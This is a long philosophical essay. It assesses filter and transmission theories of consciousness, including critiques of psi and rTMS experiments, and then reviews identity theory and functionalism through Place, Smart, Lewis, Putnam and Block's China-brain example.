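Like the comparison with the fairy, this argument works better for abilities such as recognising a face than for phenomenal consciousness. A transmission theorist could therefore replace the television analogy with William James's coloured glass. A television gets its picture from the studio, but the picture in a church window is in the glass, and the sun supplies only plain light. Replacing one red pane with a blue one changes only the colour of a saint's robe, so damage to a window can change specific details, just as damage to a brain does.

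On this version of the theory, the brain supplies memories, beliefs, character and the ability to recognise people, and only consciousness comes from outside. Masi distinguishes consciousness from thought and memory, and says that someone could hold that consciousness is non-physical but memory is in the brain.

Studies of brain damage cannot refute this version, but they don't support it either. This version lacks much of what attracted people to the transmission theory. Plain light contains nothing of the picture, so whatever survived the brain's death would have none of the dead person's memories or character. Plain light also couldn't carry news of a distant event, so the theory could no longer explain the premonitions and apparitions that impressed James.

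### Augustine and Fishman's argument

Keith Augustine and Yonatan Fishman argue from probability instead of trying to refute every version of the theory. Their chapter "The Dualist's Dilemma" contrasts the dependence thesis, that human minds need working brains to exist, with the independence thesis, that they do not. Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* quotes the chapter at length.

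Augustine asks readers to imagine two bins, one for each thesis, and a bowl of paper slips printed with facts about the mind. The slips might say that minds mature as brains mature, that injuring the brain injures the mind, or that drugs can bring on mental disorders. Each slip goes in the bin for the thesis that would lead you to expect that fact more. He thinks an honest person would put all of these slips in the bin for the first thesis.

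The parapsychologist John Palmer replied that dualists predict such facts as much as materialists do. Augustine answered that people can make any hypothesis predict what its rival predicts by adding enough untestable assumptions. In a comment on the blog post *Dualism and the Afterlife*, he calls the result a "dependence-looking independence thesis" and compares it to the idea that God created the world recently but made it look old. One of his examples is the drug PCP, which impairs people's moral judgement. If moral judgement belonged to a separate mind that worked by its own principles, he argues, a drug in the brain should not affect it so deeply.

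The philosopher William Hasker, who replied under the same post, thinks the brain gives rise to a mind that is distinct from it and that God could keep in existence after death. He says Augustine has no objective way to decide how much two interacting things may affect each other. A mathematician and a computer are separate, but a glitch in the computer can still spoil the mathematician's result. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the glitch doesn't make the mathematician worse at mathematics, whereas PCP affects the person's own judgement. Hasker also denies designing his theory to escape the evidence, since he first proposed it in 1974 for other reasons. He accepts that the neurological evidence challenges dualism, including his own, but doesn't think it is necessarily decisive.

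A worked example helps show what they disagree about. Let E be the finding that local brain damage changes specific contents of the mind. All the numbers below are invented for illustration. The receiver theories start with half of the total probability, which is generous.

| Theory | Probability before E | Probability of E if the theory is true | The two multiplied | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
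| The mind depends on the brain for its existence | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 77% |
| The brain receives one signal, which damage can weaken or retune | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 8% |
| The brain receives a separate signal for every circuit | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 15% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.52. The two receiver theories together fall from 50% to 23%. The theory of separate signals rises from 10% to 15%, but only because the single-signal theory falls so much. The theory of separate signals is still a fifth as probable as the dependence thesis, as it was before the evidence.

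If the receiver theory fits every result equally well, as a defender might say, the evidence will support it less than a rival that predicted the actual result. Suppose there were four possible results: damage has no effect on the mind, dims it as a whole, replaces it with another, or changes specific contents. The probabilities of results that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1, so no theory can give each of the four a probability of 0.8. A theory that favours none of them must give each 0.25. Whichever result occurs, it is then evidence for any rival that gave it 0.8 over the theory that gave it 0.25.

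The defender could instead wait for the result and then adopt a version of the theory that makes it certain, but this doesn't help. If there were four such versions, one for each result, they would have to share the original 50%. Split equally, that gives each version 12.5%. Multiplying 12.5% by 1 gives 0.125, the same as multiplying 50% by 0.25.

Hasker's best reply is that his theory should start with more than a small probability, because he has independent reasons to believe it. This is a fair point, and it moves the argument from neuroscience to those reasons, which for him include reasons to believe in God.

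The evidence counts against the idea that a person's mind comes from outside the brain. But the calculation doesn't favour physicalism over property dualism, and Augustine himself says that the dependence thesis is compatible with both.

### Electromagnetic signals from outside the head

Some scientists think the brain does receive signals, though ordinary physical ones. In *A Transmissive Theory of Brain Function*, Rouleau and Cimino (2022) propose that signals from outside the body cause a limited number of brain functions. These signals must bypass the senses and act directly on brain tissue, as an electromagnetic field would if it passed through the skull and altered the firing of neurons. Light that enters the eyes does not qualify. Rouleau and Cimino want to combine the production theory with James's.

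Rouleau and Cimino describe several ways this could happen. Active neurons create weak electric fields that can influence neighbouring neurons they aren't directly connected to. The brain's own fields average about 2 millivolts per millimetre, and neurons can respond to fields of about 0.3 millivolts per millimetre. The brain also contains particles of magnetite, a magnetic mineral, with high concentrations in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Rouleau and Cimino suggest that these particles might allow brain tissue to detect magnetic fields.

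These findings suggest that the proposal is physically possible, but they are far from establishing it. A neuron that responds to its neighbour's field is responding to something the brain produced. To establish the proposal, researchers would have to find a particular outside signal and show that it carries information and that some mental ability depends on it. They could shield volunteers from the signal, as in the radio finder's test with a metal box, or reproduce it artificially, and see whether the ability changed.

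Researchers measure the brain's tiny magnetic fields in rooms that block most outside magnetic fields. Volunteers in these rooms stay awake and notice nothing odd. This is good evidence that ordinary consciousness does not depend on a magnetic signal of the kind those rooms block, though some lesser ability still might.

Rouleau and Cimino borrow James's remark that a single white crow disproves the law that all crows are black. They argue that one function caused by a signal from outside the brain would likewise show that the production theory is incomplete. But this test is too easy to pass. Doctors can already make a person's thumb twitch by holding a magnetic coil against the head, and this doesn't suggest that the coil is the source of the person's mind. Even if the brain used a natural signal for some purpose, it could still produce consciousness by itself.

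Such a signal would also be physical. Rouleau and Cimino think that known forces are probably sufficient to carry it, and electromagnetism is one of the best understood parts of physics. If they are right, humans have something like an extra sense, comparable to the magnetic sense of pigeons. They also mention the neuroscientist John Eccles, who proposed that particles called "psychons" carry information to neurons from outside the brain, but nobody has measured one.

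Khatib, Robinson and Yassin (2026) build on this work in *A bioelectromagnetic hypothesis of chronic primary pain*. They suggest that pain sometimes persists after an injury has healed because of a problem that begins where consciousness and the brain interact through electromagnetic fields. On this hypothesis, inflammation and oversensitive nerves, which most researchers treat as causes of chronic pain, are later effects. Khatib and colleagues accept the standard account of pain from a fresh injury.

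Although Khatib and colleagues introduce the brain as a possible receiver, much of their evidence concerns fields that the brain itself generates. For example, they cite abnormal slow rhythms in the brains of people with chronic pain. If these rhythms cause the pain, that would help explain how the brain produces pain, but it would not support the idea that consciousness comes from outside the brain.

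### Trying to switch off the filter

Freedman, Binns and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Mind-Matter Interactions Following rTMS Induced Frontal Lobe Inhibition*, tested a different version of the filter theory. They suggest that people have psychic abilities, such as telepathy and moving objects by thought, but the frontal lobes suppress them. They think, following Henri Bergson, that such a filter might have evolved because a constant stream of irrelevant impressions would be dangerous. If the frontal lobes do suppress these abilities, inhibiting the relevant part of them should make the abilities stronger.

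The idea came from earlier work with patients. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Morris Freedman*, a sympathetic account, Freedman's first study found only chance results in healthy people and people with frontal damage, except in one patient. This patient had extensive damage on the left and seemed able to push an arrow on a screen to the right by thinking about it. Freedman's group later reported a similar result in a second patient.

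The new experiment had 108 healthy participants, randomly assigned to three groups of 36. One group received forty seconds of magnetic pulses meant to briefly suppress a frontal area on the left side of the brain. A second group received the pulses on the right, and a third received a sham treatment. Each person then tried to move an arrow to the right for about ten minutes and to the left for another ten. Half of each group started with the left. A device that produced 200 random 0s and 1s every second controlled the arrow, which moved right whenever more than 100 of them were 1s. As a comparison, the device then ran for the same number of trials with nobody in the room.

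The researchers predicted that people with suppressed left frontal lobes would push the arrow to the right more successfully than people in the sham group. They found no significant difference in their planned analysis (p = 0.31). If the pulses had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 31% of experiments like this one.

They then reanalysed the data, giving more weight to trials soon after the pulses and very little to later ones. This time the difference was significant (p = 0.006), but the effect was tiny. When the group with suppressed left frontal lobes tried to move the arrow right, there were about 0.2 extra 1s in every 200 digits.

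Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they added the weighting afterwards. They argue that the effect of the pulses wears off, and that they had predicted only that an effect exists, not how long it lasts. They also report that the result stayed significant when they moved the point at which the weights fell. But they had designed the twenty-minute task assuming that the pulses would work for twenty to thirty minutes. And a p-value of 0.006 can be taken at face value only if the researchers would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like. If they could have tried other reasonable adjustments, they were more likely to get a significant result by chance.

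The weighting also makes the main result depend mostly on 18 people in each group. The other half tried to move the arrow left first, so their rightward trials came late and counted for little. About a third of the difference between the groups arose because the sham group's arrow went further right when nobody was in the room than when people were trying to move it right. Freedman and colleagues point out that the effect was still significant in the left-stimulation group alone (p = 0.010), but that figure depends on the same weighting.

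*Cortex*, the journal that published the experiment, printed a critical comment in March 2024, *Questionable evidence for prefrontal cortex as an alleged psi inhibitor*. The comment's keywords include "pseudoscience". Freedman and colleagues themselves call for replications with an analysis plan registered in advance. They had not registered their own plan, although they had described it in a grant application.

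Psi Encyclopedia lists the experiment as the group's fourth replication, but Freedman's own team carried out all four. A separate team tested the same idea in twenty healthy volunteers. *An empirical test of the effect of brain damage in mind-over-matter experiments* reports that suppressing the front of the brain did not improve performance. The volunteers did better than chance after stimulation at the back of the brain, which was the control condition, but not after stimulation at the front. This is the opposite of what the filter theory predicts. The researchers suggest that an experimenter effect or a "trickster" effect might be at work, but a simpler explanation is that both teams were finding patterns in random numbers.

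A successful replication would show that the brain can influence a machine in some unknown way and that the frontal lobes normally prevent this. It would not show that consciousness comes from outside the brain, because the brain might produce the influence as well as suppress it.

### Psychedelics, lucidity before death and near-death experiences

Supporters of the filter theory also point to cases in which experience seems to become more intense as brain activity falls. Freedman and colleagues cite a finding that psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, reduces blood flow in part of the frontal lobes. On the filter theory, the drug may intensify experience by opening Aldous Huxley's valve.

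But if the brain normally constrains its own activity, as recent theories hold, less activity in one area can leave other areas less constrained. The details of psychedelic experience fit this explanation. Swanson reports that people on these drugs commonly see lattices and other geometric patterns, that landscapes and figures are more likely at higher doses, and that music can shape what they see and feel. They also tend to do worse on tests of memory and attention. None of this requires information from outside. It would be much better evidence for Huxley's view if someone on the drug learned something they could not have known or worked out.

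Terminal lucidity is harder to explain. Some people with severe dementia, who have not recognised their families for months or years, begin to speak clearly shortly before they die. This would be puzzling if the disease had destroyed their memories, but most likely it had only blocked access to some of them. Much of the evidence is what relatives and carers remember, so it is hard to know how complete the recoveries are or what was happening in the brain.

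The filter theory has its own difficulty with these cases. For years the damage seemed to let less of the person through, and then more came through when the brain was in an even worse state. Supporters also say that anaesthetics close the filter and psychedelics open it. Unless they can say in advance which changes will open the filter and which will close it, the theory fits every outcome equally well, so none of them supports it.

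Some people whose hearts stopped later report vivid near-death experiences, and supporters of the filter theory argue that their brains could not have produced them. But a later report does not show when the experience took place, and it may have happened while the brain was failing or recovering. Masi, who is sympathetic to the filter theory, also stresses that unresponsive patients under anaesthetic may still be conscious and not remember it later. If he is right, a lack of response is poor evidence that a patient's brain had stopped supporting experience.

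A better test would be to put a picture on top of a tall cupboard in a hospital room, out of everyone's sight, and ask patients who say they left their bodies to describe it. If they repeatedly described it correctly, and the staff did not know what it showed, the information would have reached them by some route other than the senses.

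## Could conscious states be identical with brain states?

Physicalists and property dualists can both accept that damage, drugs and electric currents change experience by changing the brain. They disagree about what experience is. According to the identity theory, each type of conscious state is identical to a type of brain state. Pain would then be something happening in the brain, not something the brain produces, just as water is H2O and not something H2O produces. Masi conflates this theory with the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity, but a by-product is separate from whatever makes it.

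The theory took its modern form in the 1950s, when many philosophers were behaviourists. A behaviourist might say that having an itch is just having a temporary tendency to scratch. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place accepted this kind of account for knowing and wanting, but he thought that pains and mental images are processes inside a person. He argued that this did not commit him to dualism, because the processes could be in the brain. J. J. C. Smart defended Place's view against a series of objections in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Herbert Feigl argued for much the same conclusion in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), a long essay first published in 1958.

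### Discovering that two things are one

Critics pointed out that "pain" does not mean "brain process". Someone who says "He is in pain but nothing is happening in his brain" is almost certainly wrong, but he doesn't contradict himself, as he would if he said that a square had three sides. Place agreed, but replied that people use "is" both to give definitions, as in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", and to say what something consists of, as in "his table is an old packing case". Nobody could learn what his table consists of from the meaning of the word "table".

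Smart's main example was lightning, which physicists discovered to be a movement of electric charges. People had talked about lightning for thousands of years without knowing this, and they could not have learned it by watching the sky more carefully. Smart stressed that the flash and the electrical discharge are one event described in two ways, not two events that occur together. By "lightning" he meant the flash in the sky, not the way it looks, which is an experience in the observer.

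The packing case is a less exact comparison because it is older than the table, so the two can't be strictly identical. Smart said he meant strict identity, as when 7 is identical with the smallest prime number greater than 5.

An identity theorist can make this claim about types of pain or only about individual instances (tokens), and Feigl allowed for both. If type identity is true, everyone who feels a certain kind of pain is in the same kind of brain state, so researchers could refute a proposed identity by finding someone who had the pain without the state. Philosophers often use "the firing of C-fibres" as a stand-in for whatever brain state neuroscientists find pain to be. Real C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry signals from the body to the spinal cord.

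### Are there truths about pains that are not truths about brains?

Critics looked for differences between pains and brain processes, because a single difference would refute the identity. One apparent difference is that people know about their pains but may know nothing about their brains. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the body, but he could still report a headache correctly.

Smart replied that people can likewise talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity. The objection fails because what someone knows about a thing depends on how they think of it. A reader in 1815 could know that the author of *Waverley* wrote novels without knowing that Walter Scott did, although they were the same man. Feigl used this example to make the point about brains and experiences.

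A harder case is the after-image that people see after looking at a bright light. It may be round and orange, yet a surgeon who opened the person's skull would find nothing round and orange there. Place thought this argument rested on the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look are describing objects on an internal cinema screen. When someone reports a green after-image, nothing inside or outside the person need be green. The person is having the kind of experience that people normally have when they look at a green patch of light. Smart agreed that there is no orange object, only the experience of seeming to see one. Just as the experience of seeing a tree has no leaves, the experience of seeming to see something orange isn't orange.

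This removes the need for an orange object. But the experience of an orange after-image still differs from that of a green one, and the person who has them can tell which is which. The identity theorist has to say what that difference is.

Critics also objected that experiences are private. Someone who sincerely says she is in pain can't be wrong, they argued, but anyone can be wrong about a brain process. Smart answered that our language has a rule that we normally accept what a person says about her own experience, because nobody yet has a better way to find out. This suggests that a neuroscientist with a much better theory might one day correct someone about her own pain. Many people would find that hard to accept, although it isn't absurd for faint or confusing sensations.

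### Max Black's objection

Even if a pain and a neural event are one event, a critic can argue that this event has two sorts of property. Smart credited this objection to the philosopher Max Black, and called it the most subtle he had considered and the one he was least confident of having answered.

The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. This was a discovery because people had picked out Venus by two features: it shines before sunrise at some times and after sunset at others. If a pain turns out to be a neural event, people must likewise have been picking out that event in two ways. Neuroscientists pick it out by its location and pattern, while the person in pain seems to pick it out by how it hurts. If hurting is a different property from anything in the neuroscientists' description, identity theorists have eliminated non-physical events but not non-physical properties,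 which makes them property dualists.

Smart tried to show that people can report an experience without mentioning any such property. On his account, someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that whatever is happening now resembles what happens when they are awake, have their eyes open, and see a real orange in good light. Philosophers call this a topic-neutral analysis because it leaves open whether the experience happens in a brain or a soul. Smart compared it to saying that someone is in the room. If that person is a doctor, the remark is about a doctor, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors.

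The analysis works only if people can notice that two things are alike without knowing in what way. Smart was not sure that they can, but they often do. For example, many people see that two brothers look alike before they notice that both have the same jaw.

More seriously, the analysis seems to leave out what orange looks like. A man blind from birth could fully understand that something is going on in his sister like what goes on when she sees an orange, but he would still not know what the after-image is like for her. His sister seems to know more than the analysis contains, and Black's objection is about that extra knowledge. Smart showed that a report of an experience need not mention a non-physical property, but not that the person who has the experience can recognise it without such a property.

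Feigl thought instead that one thing can be known in two ways, by having it and by describing it scientifically, and that people know directly the same process that neuroscientists describe from outside. He compared this to a man lost in a jungle, who sees the trees around him, and a map-maker in a balloon, who can plot their positions. Feigl warned that the comparison could mislead, since both men use their eyes. It is also open to Black's objection, because the two men see different sides of the trees.

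In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Block counted this objection among the major arguments for dualism. He thought nobody had adequately refuted it, and set out to do so himself. Physicalists now usually reply that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences, but that the property they think about in this way is physical.

### Correlation and simplicity

Suppose that neuroscientists found a type of brain activity that occurred when, and only when, people felt a certain pain. The psychologist Edwin Boring, quoted by Place in *Identity Theories*, wrote that "a perfect correlation is identity". He meant events that always occur at the same time and place. But he admitted that nobody can check where an experience is, so only the timing can be compared.

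Conscious states and brain states could occur at the same times without being identical. Place pointed out that the tides keep step with the phases of the moon, yet nobody thinks that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. He thought that we treat two observations as observations of the same event when the scientific one directly explains the everyday one. Moving electric charges explain why people see a flash of lightning, so we conclude that the flash is the movement of those charges. To show that pains are brain processes, neuroscientists would similarly have to use those processes to explain why people report the pains they do. This is a sensible test, but it can't rule out dualism, because epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have no physical effects, also expect brain processes to explain everything that people say about their pains.

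Feigl imagined a device, the autocerebroscope, that would let people watch their own brain activity on a screen while attending to how they felt. A woman growing angrier might see activity in her cortex rise at the same time. Feigl thought no evidence for the identity theory could be more direct, but he admitted that such evidence would fit equally well with the view that experiences are distinct from brain processes and merely accompany them.

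Smart therefore relied on simplicity. He compared dualism to the 19th-century naturalist Philip Gosse's idea that the world was created recently, with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute this idea, but Gosse had to accept the shape of every fossil as unexplained. Smart thought that dualists likewise have to accept many unexplained laws that link experiences to brain states. The basic laws of physics relate simple things such as particles, whereas a psychophysical law might relate an experience to an arrangement of billions of neurons. Smart called experiences of this kind "nomological danglers", a name he borrowed from Feigl. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, Feigl was objecting to mental effects that laws link to the brain but that don't cause any behaviour.

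The comparison with Gosse is unfair to dualists who hope to find a few general laws from which all the particular links would follow. Those laws would still add to physics, so simplicity favours the identity theory, but it is hard to say by how much. Smart described his own reasons as "largely a confession of faith". He also thought that simplicity decides the question only if no good philosophical argument forces us to be dualists.

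### Lewis's argument from causal roles

In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), David Lewis tried to defend the theory without appealing to simplicity. His first example was a combination lock for a bicycle chain. "Unlocked" means being in the state that typically results from setting the right combination and typically makes the lock open when pulled. The lock contains a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up. This follows from what "unlocked" means and how the lock works, so the argument doesn't need to claim that this is the simplest theory.

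Applied to pain, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pain is by definition the state with a certain causal role. Injury typically causes it, and it typically causes distress, wincing and attempts to escape.
2. Physical events, such as wincing, never need a non-physical explanation.
3. So whatever state fills the role of pain is physical.
4. Neural states are the only physical states that could plausibly fill it.
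5. Therefore pain is a neural state.

The word "typically" lets Lewis account for two cases that behaviourism could not. One is a perfect actor who winces for a lifetime without being in pain, and the other is a totally paralysed person who is in pain but cannot show it.

An epiphenomenalist might reply that pain is a non-physical effect of the neural state, and that the two are so closely tied that both count as causes of the wince. Lewis compared such an effect to the "power on" light on a machine. The light may shine whenever the current flows, but only the current turns the motor. The non-physical effect would not fill pain's causal role, so by the first premise it could not be pain.

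The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, which Lewis did not claim to prove. Many people think that a state is a pain because of how it feels, and that its causes and effects are further facts about it. They could agree that a neural state fills the whole causal role and still ask whether it hurts. Nobody can ask a similar question about the lock, because being unlocked doesn't feel like anything.

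A physicalist can also argue that pain is a brain state without defining pain by its causes and effects. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, treats it as an ordinary discovery that injury causes pain and that pain makes people avoid things. If neuroscientists find a brain state with the same causes and effects, that is good evidence that the pain and the brain state are the same thing, though it falls short of proof, as the evidence for most scientific identities does.

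### Do identities need explaining?

No matter how strong the evidence that pain is a particular pattern of neural firing, many people would still want to know why that pattern feels like pain rather than like an itch or nothing at all. Joseph Levine called this the "explanatory gap". In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), he argued that such identities leave something important unexplained and that we therefore cannot determine exactly which of them are true, though he did not conclude that they are false.

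Papineau thinks that if pain is a brain state, there is nothing to explain about why the two are identical. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask for evidence, or ask why he used two names. But it makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, since one man could not have been two. Papineau thinks people feel an explanatory gap in the case of pain only because they haven't really accepted that it is a brain state. They still picture pain as something extra that the brain produces, and then wonder how the brain produces it.

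Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker defended a similar position in 1999. Block thinks we should believe an identity because of what it helps us explain. Physicists can explain why molecules of H2O form a lattice when they slow down. If water is H2O, temperature is the average energy of molecules and freezing is the formation of a lattice, they have also explained why cooling water makes it freeze.

Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, argues that identity theorists can't say both that identities explain things and that nothing could explain an identity. If there is water in a glass because there is H2O in it and H2O is water, then we can equally say that water is H2O because water is this stuff and this stuff is H2O. He also rejects the argument that identities have no explanation because they could not have been otherwise, since mathematicians explain necessary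 truths. But he doesn't think identity theorists lose much by admitting that identities can be explained. Explanations of this sort are shallow and would hardly satisfy somebody who wondered why neural firing hurts.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply to Block and Stalnaker that a real explanation of consciousness would let us deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts. They think the explanation of water meets this standard. Someone who knew all the physical facts and understood the word "water" could work out that H2O is the clear liquid that fills the rivers and must therefore be water. But nobody could work out from the facts about neurons which neural states are painful. Papineau doubts that even the identity of water and H2O can be deduced in this way. He adds that nobody finds it mysterious that we can't deduce from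 physics that today is Tuesday.

Papineau is right that once we accept an identity, we don't need to explain why a thing is itself. But this doesn't help someone still deciding whether to accept it. Scientists can show that H2O has the features by which people recognise water, such as being clear and freezing in winter. People recognise pain by how it feels, and nobody has shown that a pattern of neural firing has that feature. An identity theorist can answer that the feeling is the firing, but this assumes that Black's objection fails. The sense of a gap may be an illusion, as Papineau thinks, or a sign that the identity is false, and we can't tell which from the fact that identities need no explanation.

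### Type identity today

Type identity is now a minority view even among physicalists, as the 2020 survey of philosophers showed. Many philosophers gave it up because creatures with very different nervous systems, such as people and octopuses, seem able to feel the same kind of pain.

The identity theory still has defenders. Thomas Polger argued for it in *Natural Minds* (2004), and in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* he reconsidered Smart's paper fifty years after it appeared. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued that the evidence that different kinds of brain state can be the same mental state is weaker than most philosophers had assumed. Christopher Hill has also defended the theory, and he and Simone Gozzano edited the essay collection *New Perspectives on Type Identity* (2012).

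Other philosophers defend the identity of mind and matter without committing themselves to brain states. Papineau uses the firing of C-fibres as his example of pain, but says he is neutral about whether pain is a strictly physical state. It might instead be something more general, such as being in any state that injury causes and that leads to avoidance. An octopus could be in such a state too.

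## Could consciousness consist in what a system does?

Functionalists think a state is a pain because of its causal role, whether it occurs in a person or an octopus. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, compares being a pain with being a carburettor. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an engine is a carburettor, whatever its material.

### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam published the classic argument in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). He argued that identity theorists would have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Any extraterrestrials that felt pain would have to be in that state too.

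Putnam admitted that pain might be the same physical state in every creature that feels it. Octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes separately and from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have produced the same physical state for pain. But he thought it very unlikely that this had happened for every psychological state. If hunger in an octopus and hunger in a mammal were different physical states, he argued, the identity theory would be false.

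This last step works only against someone who thinks every mental state is a type of brain state. Place identified only experiences with brain processes, so he could have conceded that hunger is not a type of brain state and still held that pain is.

An identity theorist could also say that pain is being in either the human brain state or the octopus one. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. The list of states would grow with every new species, and it would not explain why they are all pains.

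Putnam's positive argument starts from how we judge that an animal is thirsty: it looks for water and stops drinking when it has had enough. When two animals behave alike, that is some reason to think they have a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to think they are alike in physical detail. Putnam therefore expected psychologists to find laws that hold across species more easily than neurophysiologists would. He proposed that pain is a functional state as a scientific hypothesis, not as a definition of the word "pain".

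### A vending machine with two states

Putnam borrowed the idea of a machine table from computer science. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates it with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Coin | If the machine is in state 1 | If the machine is in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing and go to state 2 | Give a Coke and go to state 1 |
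| Dime | Give a Coke and stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel and go to state 1 |

In state 1 the machine needs ten cents, and in state 2 it needs only five more. The table explains each state partly by its relation to the other, but this is not circular, because to be in state 1 is to be in the first of two states that are related to coins, Cokes and each other as the table describes. An engineer could build the machine from levers or from transistors.

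Putnam proposed that being in pain is the same general kind of state as the vending machine's, but in a far more complicated system, one with preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. His tables also gave a probability for each change of state, whereas in the vending machine's table each change is certain.

A system must do more than match a table by luck. Suppose you shout "one" at a bucket of water twice. Afterwards you could label the bucket's physical states and the heat it gave off so that they fitted the table of a simple counting machine. Block points out that the bucket still isn't a counting machine, because a real one would also have responded correctly if you had shouted something else.

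### Defining mental states together

A machine table describes the state of the whole system, but a person can be in pain, thirsty and worried at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), most functionalists therefore prefer a method that David Lewis presented in 1972, using a technique invented by Frank Ramsey. The method starts from a theory about mental states and treats the mental words in it as unknowns, like x and y in a pair of equations.

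Block gives a toy theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" with P and "worry" with Q gives this definition:

A person is in pain if and only if there are states P and Q such that

- skin damage causes P,
- P causes Q and a cry of "ouch",
- Q causes a wrinkled brow, and
- the person is in P.

The definition contains no mental words, although the theory defined pain partly by worry. But a simple machine with artificial skin, a recording of "ouch" and a movable brow could satisfy the definition and feel nothing. Functionalists reply that the toy theory is much too small, and that a serious one would include all of pain's effects, including those on attention, memory and plans.

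Lewis wanted to base this larger theory only on common sense, meaning what everyone knows about the mind. Block objects that this common knowledge is too limited. Wine drinkers immediately recognise the taste of tannin, but few people know much about its causes and effects. Two sensations could differ even if everything commonly known about them were the same, and Lewis's definition would then count them as one.

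Other functionalists take the theory from scientific psychology, which could distinguish such sensations. But the more human detail a theory contains, the fewer other creatures fit it. An octopus whose psychology differed in detail from ours would not count as feeling pain. Block calls a theory "liberal" if things without minds fit it and "chauvinist" if some creatures with minds do not. He thinks functionalists can avoid one fault only by committing the other.

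### The role and what fills it

Suppose that the firing of C-fibres fills the role of pain in humans and some other state fills it in octopuses. Role functionalists say that pain is the property of being in some state that fills the role, so humans and octopuses can share it. Realiser functionalists say that pain is the state that fills the role, so human pain is the firing of C-fibres and octopus pain is a different state.

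Block compares pain to the winning number in a lottery, which might be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The two numbers have nothing in common that made them win, but each is the winning number. For a role functionalist, pain is like the property of being the winning number, while for a realiser functionalist it is like the particular number that won, such as 17.

Realiser functionalism is a version of the identity theory, and Lewis used it as one in his 1966 argument. But realiser functionalists give up the idea that humans and octopuses in pain are literally in the same state, which was a main reason for becoming a functionalist. Role functionalists keep that idea but find it harder to explain how pain makes anyone wince. The firing of C-fibres seems enough by itself to cause the wince, and it is unclear what the further property of having some state in that role could add.

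Neither version entails physicalism. Putnam noted that a system made of a body and a soul could have the organisation his hypothesis requires. Even the vending machine could have a soul inside it, as long as the soul always followed the table. Functionalists who are physicalists therefore need a further premise, that in our world only physical states fill the roles.

### Do different brains really share mental states?

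Multiple realisation is the idea that physically different states can be the same mental state. Jaegwon Kim questioned the argument from it in 1972. Wood, metal and glass differ in their microscopic structure, yet they can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. Human and octopus nervous systems might likewise share some physical property that is easy to miss if we look only at the differences. Block answers that it is hard even to imagine a physical property common to everything that could carry out a given machine table. This reply is convincing for all possible machines and creatures, but it leaves open how much actual animals have in common.

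In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had compared mental states loosely and brains strictly. Octopus hunger and human hunger look the same only if we ignore differences in what the two animals eat and how they find it. Their brains might look the same too if we ignored as much detail about them. Neuroscientists routinely ignore such detail when they identify the same visual areas in monkeys and people. The argument works well for monkeys but is harder to apply to octopuses, which have no cortex and have most of their neurons in their arms.

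In a 1992 paper, Kim compared pain to jade. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a discovery about one need not hold for the other. If pain has very different physical bases in different species, he argued, then it isn't a single scientific kind either, and we should expect to identify it with a different physical state in each species. A functionalist can reply that different mechanisms sometimes obey the same generalisations. Pendulum and quartz clocks, for example, both keep time. Whether pain obeys the same generalisations across species is partly a question for psychologists.

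Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter standard for multiple realisation, requiring that things do the same job by different mechanisms. In Shapiro's example, a corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings meet this standard, but steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design do not, because they pull corks in the same way. Polger and Shapiro think that few documented differences between brains meet it. Functionalists can still appeal to possible creatures, but whether those creatures would share our experiences is part of the dispute.

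An octopus's behaviour may show that it has a state with roughly the causes and effects of human pain. But the behaviour is much weaker evidence that the state feels like human pain, unless we already assume that a state's causes and effects determine how it feels. An identity theorist can therefore say that octopuses have another type of pain, which feels different from ours. The octopus example makes identity theory less attractive but does not refute it.

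### A nation-sized brain

Block objected to functionalism with an example in which the organisation seems to be present and the experience absent. He imagined an artificial body that looks human but has radio links in place of a brain. For one hour, the billion citizens of China control it with two-way radios. Satellites display a letter representing the whole system's current state. Each citizen has one simple task, such as waiting until the letter is G and a certain signal arrives from the body, then sending a signal back and changing the letter to M.

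Together, the citizens carry out a machine table that describes you. If somebody pricks its finger, the artificial body winces and complains as you would. If functionalism is true, the system made up of the citizens and the body is in pain, even if none of the citizens are. Block thought it very doubtful that the system would feel anything.

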